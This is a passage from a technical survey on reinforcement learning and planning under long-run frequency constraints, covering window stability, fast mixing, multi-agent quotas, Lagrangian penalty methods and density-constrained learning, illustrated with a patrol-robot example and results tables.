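The agent can always act optimally by choosing at random, at the start, between two stationary policies in the product and then keeping to the one it chose. One policy might be safer and the other better at reaching the goal. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, a single deterministic policy in the product is enough.

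Wagner and colleagues also translate their problem into one about long-run average rewards. The agent must announce the end component in which it intends to settle. It then earns 1 per step as long as it keeps following a route there that satisfies the requirement. A run in which the agent keeps to its announcement has an average reward of 1, so the expected average is the share of successful runs. Steady-state bounds also limit long-run averages, so they could in principle be added to the translated problem as further constraints.

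### Planning for the frequency of a sequence

An LTL formula can require that a sequence of events occur infinitely often, but not that it take up half of all steps. Huang and colleagues plan for such a share directly. They measure the share of steps that belong to the sequence "recharge, transit, gather", which differs between the two 11-step paths with equal state frequencies. The user supplies an LTL formula, a target share, a tolerance and an energy budget, and the planner looks for a route with an initial stretch followed by a cycle that repeats forever.

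The planner forms the product of the map and the automaton, then adds the energy used so far to each state. Every move uses energy, so no path in this enlarged model can return to an earlier state, and the budget allows only finitely many paths. If a path visits the same product state twice with different amounts of energy used, the part in between is a cycle that the robot can repeat. The planner lists all these cycles, discards those without an accepting state and picks the one whose share is closest to the target.

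Any route the method returns provably satisfies the formula, stays within the budget and meets the target share to within the tolerance. It is also the best among all routes whose initial stretch and first cycle together fit the budget. The share is a true long-run frequency, and the guarantees hold for the run itself, not just on average, because the model is deterministic. They don't apply if the robot might slip or take a wrong turn. The method lists every path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the budget.

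In tests with a four-legged Unitree B2, Huang and colleagues required the robot to visit the upload, recharge and gathering areas infinitely often, with an energy budget of 30 and a tolerance of 0.1.

| Target share | Share of the best route | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.706 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.833 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 0.833 | 29 |

The best route misses the last target by 0.167 because the robot must also upload, and steps on the way to the upload area don't count towards the sequence. Its share of 0.833, or 5/6, corresponds to five repetitions of the three-step sequence for every three steps spent on an upload trip. With a larger budget, the cycle could contain k repetitions per upload trip and reach k/(k + 1). No repeating cycle can reach exactly 1, because the robot would have to upload ever more rarely, like the agent that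 visits t with probability 1/n.

For maps with random outcomes, Křetínský's program is an alternative if the automaton also records the last two places. A sequence share of 0.5 then becomes an ordinary frequency of 1/6 for the product states in which the robot has just completed the sequence, so the solver needs no list of paths. The program would bound only average energy use, so ensuring that the battery never runs empty would require recording its charge level in the state as well.

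## How visits are spread over time

Two robots can both spend 20% of their time at the dock but differ greatly in how they spread their visits over time. Suppose the first chooses to return from patrol with probability 1/6 and always leaves the dock, so it patrols for 4 steps on average between one-step stops. The second always chooses to continue its patrol and leaves the dock with probability 0.4, so it patrols for 10 steps on average between stops that average 2.5 steps. By the variance formula for recorded runs, the share of 100 steps spent at the dock has a standard deviation of about 0.03 for the first robot and 0.07 for the second. If the robots upload video at the dock and can store only 30 steps of it, the first loses footage on about one patrol in 5,600 and the second on about one in 24.

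### Window frequencies

The window frequency of a set of states is the share of n consecutive steps (a window) that the agent spends in the set. In *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, local stability is the probability that the frequencies in a window with a random starting point stay close to the long-run ones. A device that meets a limit of one failure a month on average could still have a 20% chance of failing twice within two weeks, and its users would probably call it unreliable.

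The paper's main example is a system that should run 90% of the time and undergo maintenance the other 10%, ideally with exactly one maintenance step in every 10. The best stationary policy starts maintenance with probability 1/9 at each running step and ends it after one step. Only 43% of its 10-step windows contain exactly one maintenance step. A policy that counts nine running steps before each maintenance step satisfies this in every window, but it needs nine memory states. A randomized policy with fewer memory states reaches 74%.

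Memory helps because a stationary policy can't depend on the time since the last visit. Alarms may end a patrol at any step, so the patrol robot's visits to the dock can't be perfectly regular, but counting steps still helps. Suppose a third robot counts its patrol steps since it last docked. It returns with probability 0.145 on the fourth step and always returns on the fifth. It leaves the dock after one step, and its dock frequency is again 0.2.

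| Robot | 5-step windows with exactly one dock step | 5-step windows with none | Standard deviation of docked share over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| always continues; leaves with probability 0.4 | 19% | 52% | 0.069 |
| returns with probability 1/6; always leaves | 51% | 25% | 0.031 |
| counts patrol steps; always leaves | 78% | 11% | 0.013 |

All three robots earn the same reward of 0.8 per step.

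### Searching for regular policies

To search for such policies automatically, the user chooses a function that scores how bad a set of frequencies is. The score could be the distance from a target, or 0 if all the bounds hold and 1 if they don't. The local badness of a policy is the expected score of a random window, using whichever window length up to a limit d gives the lowest expected score. The definition allows lengths shorter than d because a longer window can score worse. A robot that repeats four patrol steps and one dock step has a dock frequency of exactly 0.2 in every 5-step window, but 1/6 or 1/3 in a 6-step window.

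Minimizing local badness is NP-hard, even if every move is deterministic. The proof again uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Suppose the agent must visit each of a network's n junctions exactly once in every n consecutive steps. Moving this n-step window forward by one step drops one junction and adds one, so the two must be the same. The agent must therefore repeat a single tour of all the junctions. Randomization made this problem easy for ordinary long-run frequencies, but neither randomization nor memory helps here.

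The algorithm LocalSynt avoids looking at windows during the search. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy's probabilities in the direction that most improves a weighted sum of three measures:

- how far the long-run frequencies are from the objective
- how much the time between visits to the same kind of state varies
- how much of that variation remains once the agent's current memory state is known

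The second measure is closely linked to window frequencies. If the intervals between successive dock steps are independent, with mean μ and variance σ², the docked share of n steps has a variance of about σ²/(μ³n). Every robot in the table above has a mean interval of 5 steps, but the standard deviations are 7.7, 3.5 and 1.4. Deterministic robots score best on the third measure. A robot that alternates between patrols of exactly 2 and exactly 6 steps gets a perfect score, because its memory determines each interval, but it does poorly on the second measure.

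Linear equations give the mean and variance of these intervals, so the computation needed for each improvement step doesn't depend on the window length. In a test with a target of 80% running and 20% maintenance, policies with more memory did better. But too much weight on regularity led to policies that missed the target. The worst one switched between running and maintenance at every step, which is perfectly regular but gives a maintenance share of 50%.

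A second test used a ring of n places, where the agent can stay or move to the next place. Each place's target share was proportional to its number, and the agent had too little memory to count all the steps it should stay. The table compares LocalSynt with the better of two hand-designed policies. The scores are average distances from the target, so lower is better.

| Places | Longest window | Better hand-designed policy | LocalSynt |
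|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.103 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 21 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| 7 | 28 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 36 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

LocalSynt's advantage is large for four and six places and small for seven. In most cases its policies also miss the long-run target slightly, because doing so brings the typical window closer to the target. An operator with a strict long-run floor would need to raise the floor by a margin before using these policies.

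The same team then found a way to optimize the windows directly. *Multiple Mean-Payoff Optimization under Local Stability Constraints* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) averages the badness over all windows of one fixed length. The motivating example is a company that spends $1,000 a day on average. The company can cope if its daily average is close to that figure every month, but an occasional month at $5,000 a day could ruin it, even if it spends nothing in most other months.

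Evaluating a policy path by path takes too long, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the window length. Klaška and colleagues merge all paths that end in the same state with the same running totals. For the docked share of a 30-step window, for example, the program groups paths only by the robot's current state and the number of dock steps so far, which is at most 30. The calculation also yields the gradient with little extra computation.

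They tested the method on 100 combinations of ring size and window length for which they could work out the best possible result by hand. Scores range from 0, for an optimal policy, to 1. They ran the search 500 times for each combination, with one to five memory states per place. The best policy found was optimal in 40% of the combinations and scored at most 0.1 in all of them. But only 6% of individual searches found an optimal policy, and only 27% found one that scored 0.1 or less, so the method depends on many restarts. Randomization partly made up for missing memory, since policies with too few memory states to be optimal still came fairly close on average.

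### A guarantee for every window

Some windows can be very bad even when the average badness is low. *Stability in Graphs and Games* (Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues, 2016) studies limits that apply to every window. The user sets a window length W, a distance D between checkpoints, and a lower and an upper bound. The average reward over the W steps after each checkpoint must lie between the bounds. If D = 1, a window starts at every step, which suits a video stream that must never stutter. Windows that don't overlap, with D = W, suit a daily production target.

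The choice of D affects the patrol robot's reward. Suppose the robot must dock at least once in every window of five steps. If D = 1, it can never patrol for more than four steps in a row, so it has to return on the fourth. Alarms often bring it back sooner, so it patrols 77.5% of the time instead of 80%. If D = 5, it needs to dock only once in each block of five steps, and it can wait until the last step unless an alarm has already sent it to the dock. It patrols 79.3% of the time in this case, but it may take as many as eight patrol steps between consecutive stops.

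An upper bound on every window is harder to guarantee. Three alarms in quick succession can put the robot at the dock for three steps out of five, even if it always leaves at once. However unlikely this is, it eventually happens in almost every run, so no policy can guarantee that the robot spends less than 60% of every 5-step window at the dock. A hard guarantee must hold as if an opponent chose the random outcomes, and the models in *Stability in Graphs and Games* have a second player instead of probabilities.

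The paper's algorithm constructs an automaton that reads the history and rules out every move that could lead to a violation. For the patrol robot with D = 1, the automaton only has to count patrol steps and forbid "continue" on the fourth. The operator can then maximize the long-run reward over the remaining moves. But in general the automaton can be very large, and the problem is NP-hard even without an opponent. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of checkpoints per window, W/D.

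The long-run variance of the per-step reward does not measure stability, because it ignores the order in which rewards arrive. If the reward is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, a dock frequency of 0.2 gives a variance of 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16, whether the robot docks every fifth step or for 42 hours after each week on patrol. Distinguishing the two patterns requires a measure that compares several steps at once, such as a window frequency.

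### Reaching the target quickly

Timing also matters at the start of a run, or after a technician has moved the robot. *Fast Mixing Steady-State Control in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 ICML paper, adds a speed requirement to the steady-state control problem of Akshay and colleagues. Given an ergodic MDP and a target distribution, the agent must converge to the target as fast as possible from any start.

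If a patrol robot has a dock frequency of exactly 0.2, then b = 4a, and each step multiplies the gap between its current and long-run dock probabilities by r = 1 − 5a, where a can lie between 0.1 and 0.25. Convergence is fastest when a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, because r is then zero. With these values, the robot returns with probability 1/9 and leaves the dock with probability 0.8, and its dock probability is 0.2 after one step, wherever it started.

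In larger chains, the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value corresponds to r. In the long run, the gap shrinks by about a factor of this absolute value per step. But this value is generally not a convex function of the policy, so a mixture of two policies that converge quickly can converge slowly. The following MDP has three places, each with a target frequency of 1/3. Each cell gives the probabilities of going to A, B and C.

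| Place | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |
| B | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |
| C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

If the agent always takes the first action, or always takes the second, it is equally likely to be in each place after two steps, wherever it starts. The eigenvalue is then 0. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between the two actions, the eigenvalue is 0.29, and the probabilities get closer to equal but never become exactly equal.

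*Fast Mixing Steady-State Control* therefore replaces the eigenvalue with a substitute that leads to a convex program, which standard solvers can handle. A closely related paper, *Trading-off Reward Maximization and Stability in Sequential Decision Making* (Corso, Mussi and Metelli, 2025), uses the second-largest singular value of a rescaled transition matrix for state-action pairs as its substitute. The singular value limits how much of the gap can remain after each step, so it is never smaller than the eigenvalue and gives a guaranteed speed. However, minimizing it may select a different policy than minimizing the eigenvalue would. In the example with three places, the singular value is 0.58 if the agent always takes the same action and 0.41 if it tosses the coin. Minimizing it would select the coin toss, which has the worst eigenvalue of all policies that meet the target.

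Corso and colleagues want to balance reward against speed, so they don't fix a target. To keep the program convex, they start from the occupation measure with the highest reward and search only within a distance δ of it. This limits the loss of reward per step to δ times the largest reward times the square root of the number of state-action pairs, which is 2δ for the patrol robot. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee an improvement in the new policy's own bound on the eigenvalue.

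When the transition probabilities are unknown, *Fast Mixing Steady-State Control* estimates them from recorded data. Its algorithm, FMSS-SV, works offline, so the agent doesn't explore while the algorithm computes the policy. The number of states must be small enough to list in a table. The paper also bounds how much estimation errors affect the convergence speed and the policy, and gives the number of samples that suffice.

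A target can also make fast convergence impossible, a finding that Corso and colleagues cite from *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). In the example with three states in a row, the agent can only rarely cross from one end to the other if the middle state has a frequency of 0.01. If it leaves each end with probability 0.01 per step, the effect of starting at one end instead of the other fades by just 1% per step. *Active Exploration* relaxes the target to speed up convergence. It first looks for a fast-mixing chain with suitable frequencies, then for the policy whose frequencies are closest to those of the chain.

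A robot that converges faster can make less regular visits. The patrol robot with r = 0 converges faster than the one with r = −0.25, but its standard deviation over 100 steps is higher, at 0.04 compared with 0.031. A robot that repeats four patrol steps and one dock step never converges to a fixed probability, yet every five-step window contains exactly four patrol steps and one dock step. *Rapidly Converging Time-Discounted Ergodicity on Graphs for Active Inspection of Confined Spaces* (2025) uses this difference for robots with limited inspection time. It minimizes the second-largest eigenvalue rather than its absolute value, and the resulting chain's time averages approach the target faster than those of the fastest-mixing chain. For the patrol robot, this rule would select r = −0.25.

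Fast mixing can also speed up learning. In *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) penalize a learner for straying from a reference policy that mixes quickly. Suppose a share β of the state distribution after m steps of the reference policy is the same for every starting state, and the penalty keeps each action's probability at or above γ times its reference value. With a known model, every m updates then multiply the remaining error by at most 1 − β · γ^(m−1). If the patrol robot's reference policy is the one with r = 0, then β = 1 for m = 2, and γ = 0.5 at least halves the error every two updates. A stronger penalty raises γ but moves the solution further from the best policy. The method doesn't include steady-state bounds, so an operator would still have to add them or check the result against them.

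### Several agents sharing a quota

When several agents share a minimum frequency, Jonáš and colleagues count each step only once, so simultaneous visits count as one. If two patrol robots each dock 20% of the time and move independently, the dock is in use 1 − 0.8 · 0.8 = 36% of the time, not 40%.

Jonáš and colleagues use a loop of two states to show how much timing can matter. In v₁ the agent can wait or move to v₂, and from v₂ it must return to v₁. Two agents that start in different states and never wait achieve frequencies of (1, 1), because each state always has an agent in it. If both agents instead wait with a small positive probability, such as one in a million, they eventually fall into step. When only one of them waits, they switch between moving together and moving in opposite phases, so in the long run they spend about half the time in each pattern. They visit v₂ at every step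 when in opposite phases and at every second step when together, so the frequency of v₂ falls to about 0.75.

Waiting makes the agents' long-run positions independent. Each spends at most half its time in v₂, so the frequency of v₂ can't exceed 1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75.

So two agents, unlike one, can't always get close to attainable frequencies with policies that take every available action with positive probability. Stationary policies that may leave some actions out aren't always enough either. In a triangle where agents can wait only at u₁, two agents that start two steps apart and always wait there for exactly one extra step achieve frequencies of 1 at u₁ and 0.5 at each of the other two states. Each agent needs one bit of memory to know whether it has already waited. Without memory, at least one frequency is off by 1/9 or more. In another example, two agents with any fixed amount of memory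 can't get arbitrarily close to the target frequencies, whereas a single agent needs unlimited memory only to achieve certain frequencies exactly.

Even evaluating a given set of policies can be hard. If three agents follow rounds of 7, 11 and 13 steps, their joint pattern repeats only after 1,001 steps. For ten agents with rounds whose lengths are the first ten primes, it takes about 6.5 billion steps.

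| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can one agent meet given minimum frequencies? | polynomial time |
| Can two agents meet them, if both use stationary policies or a fixed amount of memory? | NP-hard |
| Can a given number of agents meet minimums for groups of states, with any amount of memory? | PSPACE-hard |
| Do given stationary policies keep a certain state occupied all the time in the long run? | coNP-hard |

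Unless P = NP, none of the hard problems in the table has an efficient general solution, even when no move has a random outcome.

Jonáš and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm for policies that take every action with positive probability. In a strongly connected environment, all such policies have the same period, so their joint frequencies are easy to compute. Choosing all the policies at once would still require nonlinear equations, because the agents' frequencies are multiplied together, so the algorithm adds one agent at a time and leaves the earlier policies unchanged. If the first robot docks 20% of the time, a second robot with dock frequency f raises the share of time the dock is in use to 0.2 + 0.8f, which is linear in f. The dock is in use half the time if f = 0.375. A linear program finds the best policy for each new agent. If the environment is periodic, the algorithm also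 tries each phase in which the new agent could start.

The tests used 3,600 problems on random graphs with up to 400 states and up to 30 groups of states, each group with a minimum visit frequency. The comparison method computed one policy for a single agent, gave it to all agents and staggered their starts.

| | One agent at a time | Shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents needed | 10.40 | 16.65 |
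| Average time, aperiodic graphs | 0.97 s | 0.10 s |
| Average time, periodic graphs | 3.57 s | 0.03 s |

The algorithm needed fewer agents in 3,163 problems and more in 85. The longest computation took 29 seconds, which is little time to spend if each agent is an expensive robot. The reduction in agents comes mainly from dividing up the work, since it also appears on aperiodic graphs, where the starting positions make no difference in the long run.

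The algorithm can't find solutions that require agents to coordinate their timing. In the two-state loop, it needs four agents to keep v₂ occupied at least 90% of the time, although two coordinated agents could keep it occupied permanently. The operator can sometimes avoid this problem by removing actions. If agents can't wait in v₁, the loop has period 2, and the algorithm would start the second agent in the opposite phase from the first.

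## Learning to meet the bounds with penalties

Writing down the linear program requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, the agent can still try out policies and count its visits to each state. Most learning methods use these counts to set a penalty for each bound and include the penalties in the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then handle most of the learning, because it only has to maximize a single reward.

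### The learning loop

Suppose the agent must spend at least a share l of its time in a set L, so that f(L) − l must not be negative. Penalty methods multiply this difference by a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and add it to the average reward. The result is the Lagrangian:

average reward + λ · (f(L) − l).

For a ceiling u, the added term is λ · (u − f(L)). In a specification with several bounds, each bound gets its own multiplier. Since f(L) is a long-run average, the Lagrangian is also an average reward per step. If the patrol robot has a dock floor of 0.2, it earns a bonus of λ for each step at the dock and loses 0.2λ on every step, wherever it is.

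Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a learning loop for long-run averages that repeats three steps:

1. Find a policy that maximizes the priced reward for the current λ.
2. Follow it for an epoch of T₀ steps and measure the share of steps in L.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ − η · (share − l)), where η is a step size.

The penalty multiplier rises after an epoch with too few visits and falls after one with more than enough. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the more common version of this method, which bounds a discounted total and improves the policy by gradient ascent between multiplier updates.

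A small step size η can prolong violations. If the patrol robot starts with λ = 0, it follows continue/leave and docks 1/11 of the time, which is 0.109 below the floor. With η = 0.5, λ rises by 0.055 per epoch and passes 1 after 19 epochs. With η = 0.01, this takes 917 epochs, and the robot violates the floor in all of them. De Cooman and Suykens also warn that penalties overshoot and oscillate if they change faster than the agent can learn their consequences.

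If no policy can meet a bound, the bound's multiplier never converges. For example, the patrol robot cannot meet a dock ceiling of 0.05, so the multiplier for that ceiling grows by at least 0.04η every epoch. A multiplier that keeps growing suggests that the specification cannot be met, although slow learning can look the same for a while.

### Why no fixed price gives 20%

For the patrol robot, the right penalty weight is 1, the rate at which the linear program trades reward for docking. But no weight makes a dock frequency of 0.2 the robot's only best choice, so the loop can't just find the right weight and stop.

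| Bonus λ per docked step | Best policy | Dock frequency | Highest value of the Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | continue/leave | 1/11 | 10/11 − 0.109λ |
| exactly 1 | all policies tie | anything from 1/11 to 1 | 0.8 |
| above 1 | rest forever | 1 | 0.8λ |

The last column is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.8, the best reward that the floor allows. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a general theorem that these two values are equal for constrained problems of this kind. From the right λ, we can therefore find how much reward the robot can get, but not how it can get it.

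Their own example is a monitoring task with three places. From R₀ the agent must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the task, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. If both bonuses are below 1, however, the best policy returns to R₀ at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If the bonus for R₁ is above 1 and higher than the bonus for R₂, the best policy stays in R₁ forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy is optimal.

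Ties in penalized reward are common. For any fixed penalty weights, some deterministic policy maximizes the penalized reward, but a bound often forces the best compliant policy to randomize. With the right weights, both policies maximize the penalized reward, so a learner that relies only on this reward cannot use it to single out the compliant one.

### Switching and averaging

The loop can still meet the floor if it never stops. With η = 0.5 and epochs of 100 steps, λ rises by about 0.055 in each epoch of continue/leave and falls by about 0.4 in each epoch of rest. Once λ has reached 1, the robot rests in about 12% of epochs and follows continue/leave in the other 88%. Its dock frequency is 0.12 + 0.88/11 = 0.2, and its reward is 0.8 per step. This robot switches between the two policies within each run, whereas the robot that draws lots keeps one policy for a whole run and matches these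 proportions only across runs.

A short calculation shows why this works. If λ starts at 0, each update adds at least η · (0.2 − share). After K epochs, the average dock share is therefore at least

0.2 − λ/(ηK).

The penalty λ can't grow without limit, because the robot rests as soon as λ exceeds 1. In this example λ never exceeds 1.1, so the shortfall after K epochs is at most 2.2/K, or 0.0022 after 1,000 epochs.

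Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin and that the epochs give unbiased estimates of the frequencies. Then almost every run meets all the floors, and the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best, where B is the largest possible gap between a one-step signal and its floor. For the patrol robot, B is 0.8, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.16 at η = 0.5, though the robot loses nothing in the long run.

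The theorem applies only to the sequence of policies as a whole. If the operator stops training and installs the latest policy, the robot will dock either 9% of the time or all the time. In a simulation of the monitoring task with 1,000 epochs of ten steps, the average share of time in R₁ over all epochs was the required 1/3, but none of the epochs that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues plot had exactly that share.

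Gradient methods also switch policies, but late. In a second simulation, with 400,000 epochs, the penalty weight for R₁ passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy changed only at about epoch 390,000. The agent first had to relearn how to behave under the new weight. Meanwhile the weight kept rising, and the temporary violations were larger.

The operator can keep an average of the learned policies, but whether it meets the floor depends on how the operator averages them. Wei and colleagues draw one of the policies at random for each run, which meets the floor only in expectation. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write the average as a mean of the policies themselves. Read literally, this means averaging the action probabilities in each state, which fails for the patrol robot. Mixing 88% continue/leave with 12% continue/rest makes the robot leave the dock with probability 0.88, so its dock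 frequency is 0.1/0.98 = 0.10.

Averaging the occupation measures does work. If the robot counts how often it has taken each action over many epochs, the shares approach those of the linear program's solution, in which the robot leaves with probability 0.4. The counts require a table with an entry for every state and action. For a neural network, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues see no practical way to represent the average except by storing every policy produced during training.

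### Rewarding randomness

De Cooman and Suykens prefer actor-critic methods when the best policy may be randomized. These methods learn action probabilities explicitly, while methods that learn only the value of each action usually end with a deterministic policy. In some tests, they add an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable choices, to make the agent explore.

An entropy bonus can also break the tie. Suppose the patrol robot always continues on patrol, and each step at the dock earns an extra 0.1 times the entropy of its choice between leaving and resting. When the multiplier is 0.953, the only optimal probability of leaving is 0.4. The multiplier can then settle, and the operator can keep the final policy.

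The smaller the entropy weight, the more precise the penalty multiplier has to be. With an entropy weight of 0.1, a multiplier that is too high by 0.01 raises the dock frequency from 0.20 to 0.22. With a weight of 0.01, the same error raises it to 0.95. De Cooman and Suykens gradually lower the weight during training so that the reward matters more towards the end. In a problem like this one, that brings the tie back. Keeping the weight larger avoids this but can reduce the reward in environments where random actions do harm.

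### Keeping the shortfall in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead propose making the multiplier λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy π(action | s, λ) that maximizes the penalized reward for every λ in some range. During operation, it stops learning but keeps updating λ, and the policy responds immediately to the current value. The required shares don't affect which policy is best at a given λ, because they only subtract a constant from the reward. An operator could therefore change the floor from 0.2 to 0.25 without retraining, provided λ stays within the range covered in training.

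As long as the multiplier stays above 0, it equals η/T₀ times the number of visits the agent is behind, so it serves as a memory of past visits. With η = 0.5 and one-step epochs, the patrol robot heads for the dock whenever it is more than two visits behind, and otherwise patrols. Ross studied steering policies of this kind. The epoch length also determines how visits are spread over time. With one-step epochs the robot docks briefly and often, while with 100-step epochs it rests for about 100 steps at a time.

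Their larger test is a continuous 10 × 10 area with four regions, where the agent must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. After a million training iterations, they ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers at every step. All 100 runs met all four minimums, most of them comfortably. This shows that the method can meet several minimums at once in individual runs. But the minimums add up to only half the agent's time, and the agent had no other reward to pursue, so the test gives little indication of how much reward the method gives up.

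*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost, rather than a price, to the state and penalizes the agent when that cost exceeds the limit. Seeing this total lets the agent learn which actions caused a violation. In an endless run, the total would grow forever, so a robot with a steady-state bound should track its shortfall instead. The patrol robot's shortfall z rises by 0.2 with each patrol step and falls by 0.8 with each dock step.

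Yu and colleagues build *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* on such a variable. Their concern is that every change of a multiplier also changes the reward, and with it all the values the agent has estimated. They avoid this with a fixed reward that depends on z. If z′ is the shortfall after the step, the agent earns

R(s, action) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where the potential Φ(z) is 0 for z ≤ 0, Λz²/(2W) up to z = W, and Λ(z − W/2) beyond that, for constants Λ and W. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the last, so the agent maximizes its total reward minus Φ of the final shortfall.

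The slope of Φ acts as a bonus for each extra visit, rising from 0 to at most Λ as the shortfall z grows. With Λ = 2 and W = 10, the slope is 0.2z up to z = 10. An extra visit to the dock is worth the lost patrol step when the bonus exceeds 1, which happens once z exceeds about 5. A robot that plans far enough ahead will therefore keep bringing its shortfall back to about five visits, a negligible share of a long run. Λ has to exceed the same threshold of 1. With Λ = 0.5, the robot would never dock on purpose, however far behind it was.

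Yu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded its budget. That suits a limit that must never be broken, but a patrol robot with no initial allowance would break the limit on its first patrol step. Their own method requires a very large state space because it records z in steps of 1/√T, where T is the planned number of steps, over a range from −2T to 2T. For T = 10,000, each of the robot's two states has about four million copies. However, the agent knows how z changes, so it only has to learn the transitions between the two original states.

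### Bounds on visit density

Deep reinforcement learning took up bounds on individual states around 2021. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user give each state s a lower and an upper bound on its density, which they define as

ρ(s) = Pr(S₀ = s) + γ · Pr(S₁ = s) + γ² · Pr(S₂ = s) + …

They call this density "stationary", but it is the discounted visit share divided by 1 − γ, not a long-run frequency.

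Their method rests on a duality between densities and Q-functions, which give the expected discounted reward after each action in each state. Maximizing reward under density bounds is equivalent to maximizing an adjusted reward without bounds,

R(s, action) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s),

provided σ₋ and σ₊ are the right multipliers for the lower and upper bounds. The algorithm therefore alternates between standard reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward, an estimate of the densities from recorded episodes, and an update of the multipliers. In continuous environments, it estimates densities by smoothing over nearby visits and interpolates the multipliers between sampled states.

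Qin and colleagues argue that ordinary cost constraints can't replace direct bounds on states, because each state with its own bound would need its own cost and value function. That is a problem for a map with a thousand different limits. A steady-state specification with three or four sets needs only three or four costs, so direct bounds have little advantage there.

In Qin and colleagues' main experiment, electric vehicles drive through a map of Manhattan with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. The vehicles must keep enough charge without crowding the stations. Qin and colleagues compared their density method with three others, including constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits discounted costs, and its variant PCPO. All four methods kept the vehicles charged enough, but only the density method kept the stations below their limits, and it earned the most reward. It also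 did well on simulated robots, on a motor that must not run hot for long, and on a drone that sprays five parts of a field with different amounts of pesticide.

Discounting fits the charging problem poorly because it gives less weight to cars that arrive later, even though they take up just as much room. At γ = 0.99, a car that reaches a station at step 69 counts half as much as one that starts there. The method also doesn't guarantee that the constraints are met during learning, and Qin and colleagues report occasional violations in the early iterations.

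They do prove that the multipliers end up close to the best ones even if each policy update is slightly wrong. But the proof requires a strongly convex objective, which rules out ties for the best solution. The patrol robot's average reward is linear in the frequencies, so the proof doesn't cover it unless the user adds a regularizing term, as Qin and colleagues suggest for such cases.

In 2024, De Cooman and Suykens included density bounds in a broader framework. Their algorithm, DualCRL, learns a bonus for each state-action pair whose density has a lower bound and a penalty for each whose density has an upper bound. At the optimum, only bounds that hold with equality have a nonzero bonus or penalty. The framework also covers costs on moves between successive states and bounds on the probability of an action in a given state, such as "of the steps in P, at most a tenth use return". The densities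 are again discounted.

The tests are small enough to inspect by eye. In one, an agent walking along a cliff learned to go around two unstable squares and two ridges. In the other, a pendulum learned to swing up on the left because the upper right was nearly off limits, though it still appeared in the upper right when an episode started there. In both tests, the bounds on states are upper limits close to zero. Neither test sets an intermediate share such as 20%, for which the tie between policies would cause trouble.

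### ACPO and long-run averages

The ACPO algorithm (Agnihotri et al., 2024) trains neural networks under limits on long-run average costs. It is a trust-region method, which changes the policy only slightly at each update so that data from the old policy still predict how the new one will perform.

The prediction uses the advantage of an action, meaning how much more total reward the agent expects if it takes that action once than if it follows its policy throughout. CPO relies on a discounted version of this prediction. Its guarantee says that the discounted average reward improves by at least

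(expected advantage) − 2γε/(1 − γ) · (change in policy),

where ε is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. The factor in front of ε is 198 at γ = 0.99 and 1,998 at γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The guarantee then permits an arbitrarily large loss for any change in the policy, so it is useless for long-run averages.

ACPO replaces γ/(1 − γ) with a constant σ that depends on how quickly the Markov chains mix. Agnihotri and colleagues define σ as the largest value of 1/√(1 − r) over all policies, where r is any eigenvalue of the chain other than 1. For the patrol robot, r is 1 − a − b. They claim the long-run distribution changes by at most σ times the average change in action probabilities.

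That claim is too optimistic, as a variant of the patrol robot shows. In this variant, the robot always continues on patrol. At the dock it can leave or linger, and lingering keeps it there with probability 0.99. Every policy is ergodic, and σ is 1/√0.11, or 3.0. A robot that chooses to leave with probability 0.04 has a dock frequency of 0.67. If it switches to lingering every time, the average change in its action probabilities is 0.67 · 0.04 = 0.027. Under the claim, its dock frequency should rise by at most 0.08, but it rises by 0.24, to 0.91.

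A factor of 1/(1 − r), without the square root, would be large enough. Kemeny's constant, the expected travel time to a state drawn from the long-run distribution, would be too. An earlier bound used this constant, and Agnihotri and colleagues set out to improve on it. Their worst-case guarantees for reward and cost therefore can't be trusted when policies mix slowly. But the algorithm never calculates σ, so the error doesn't affect its test results.

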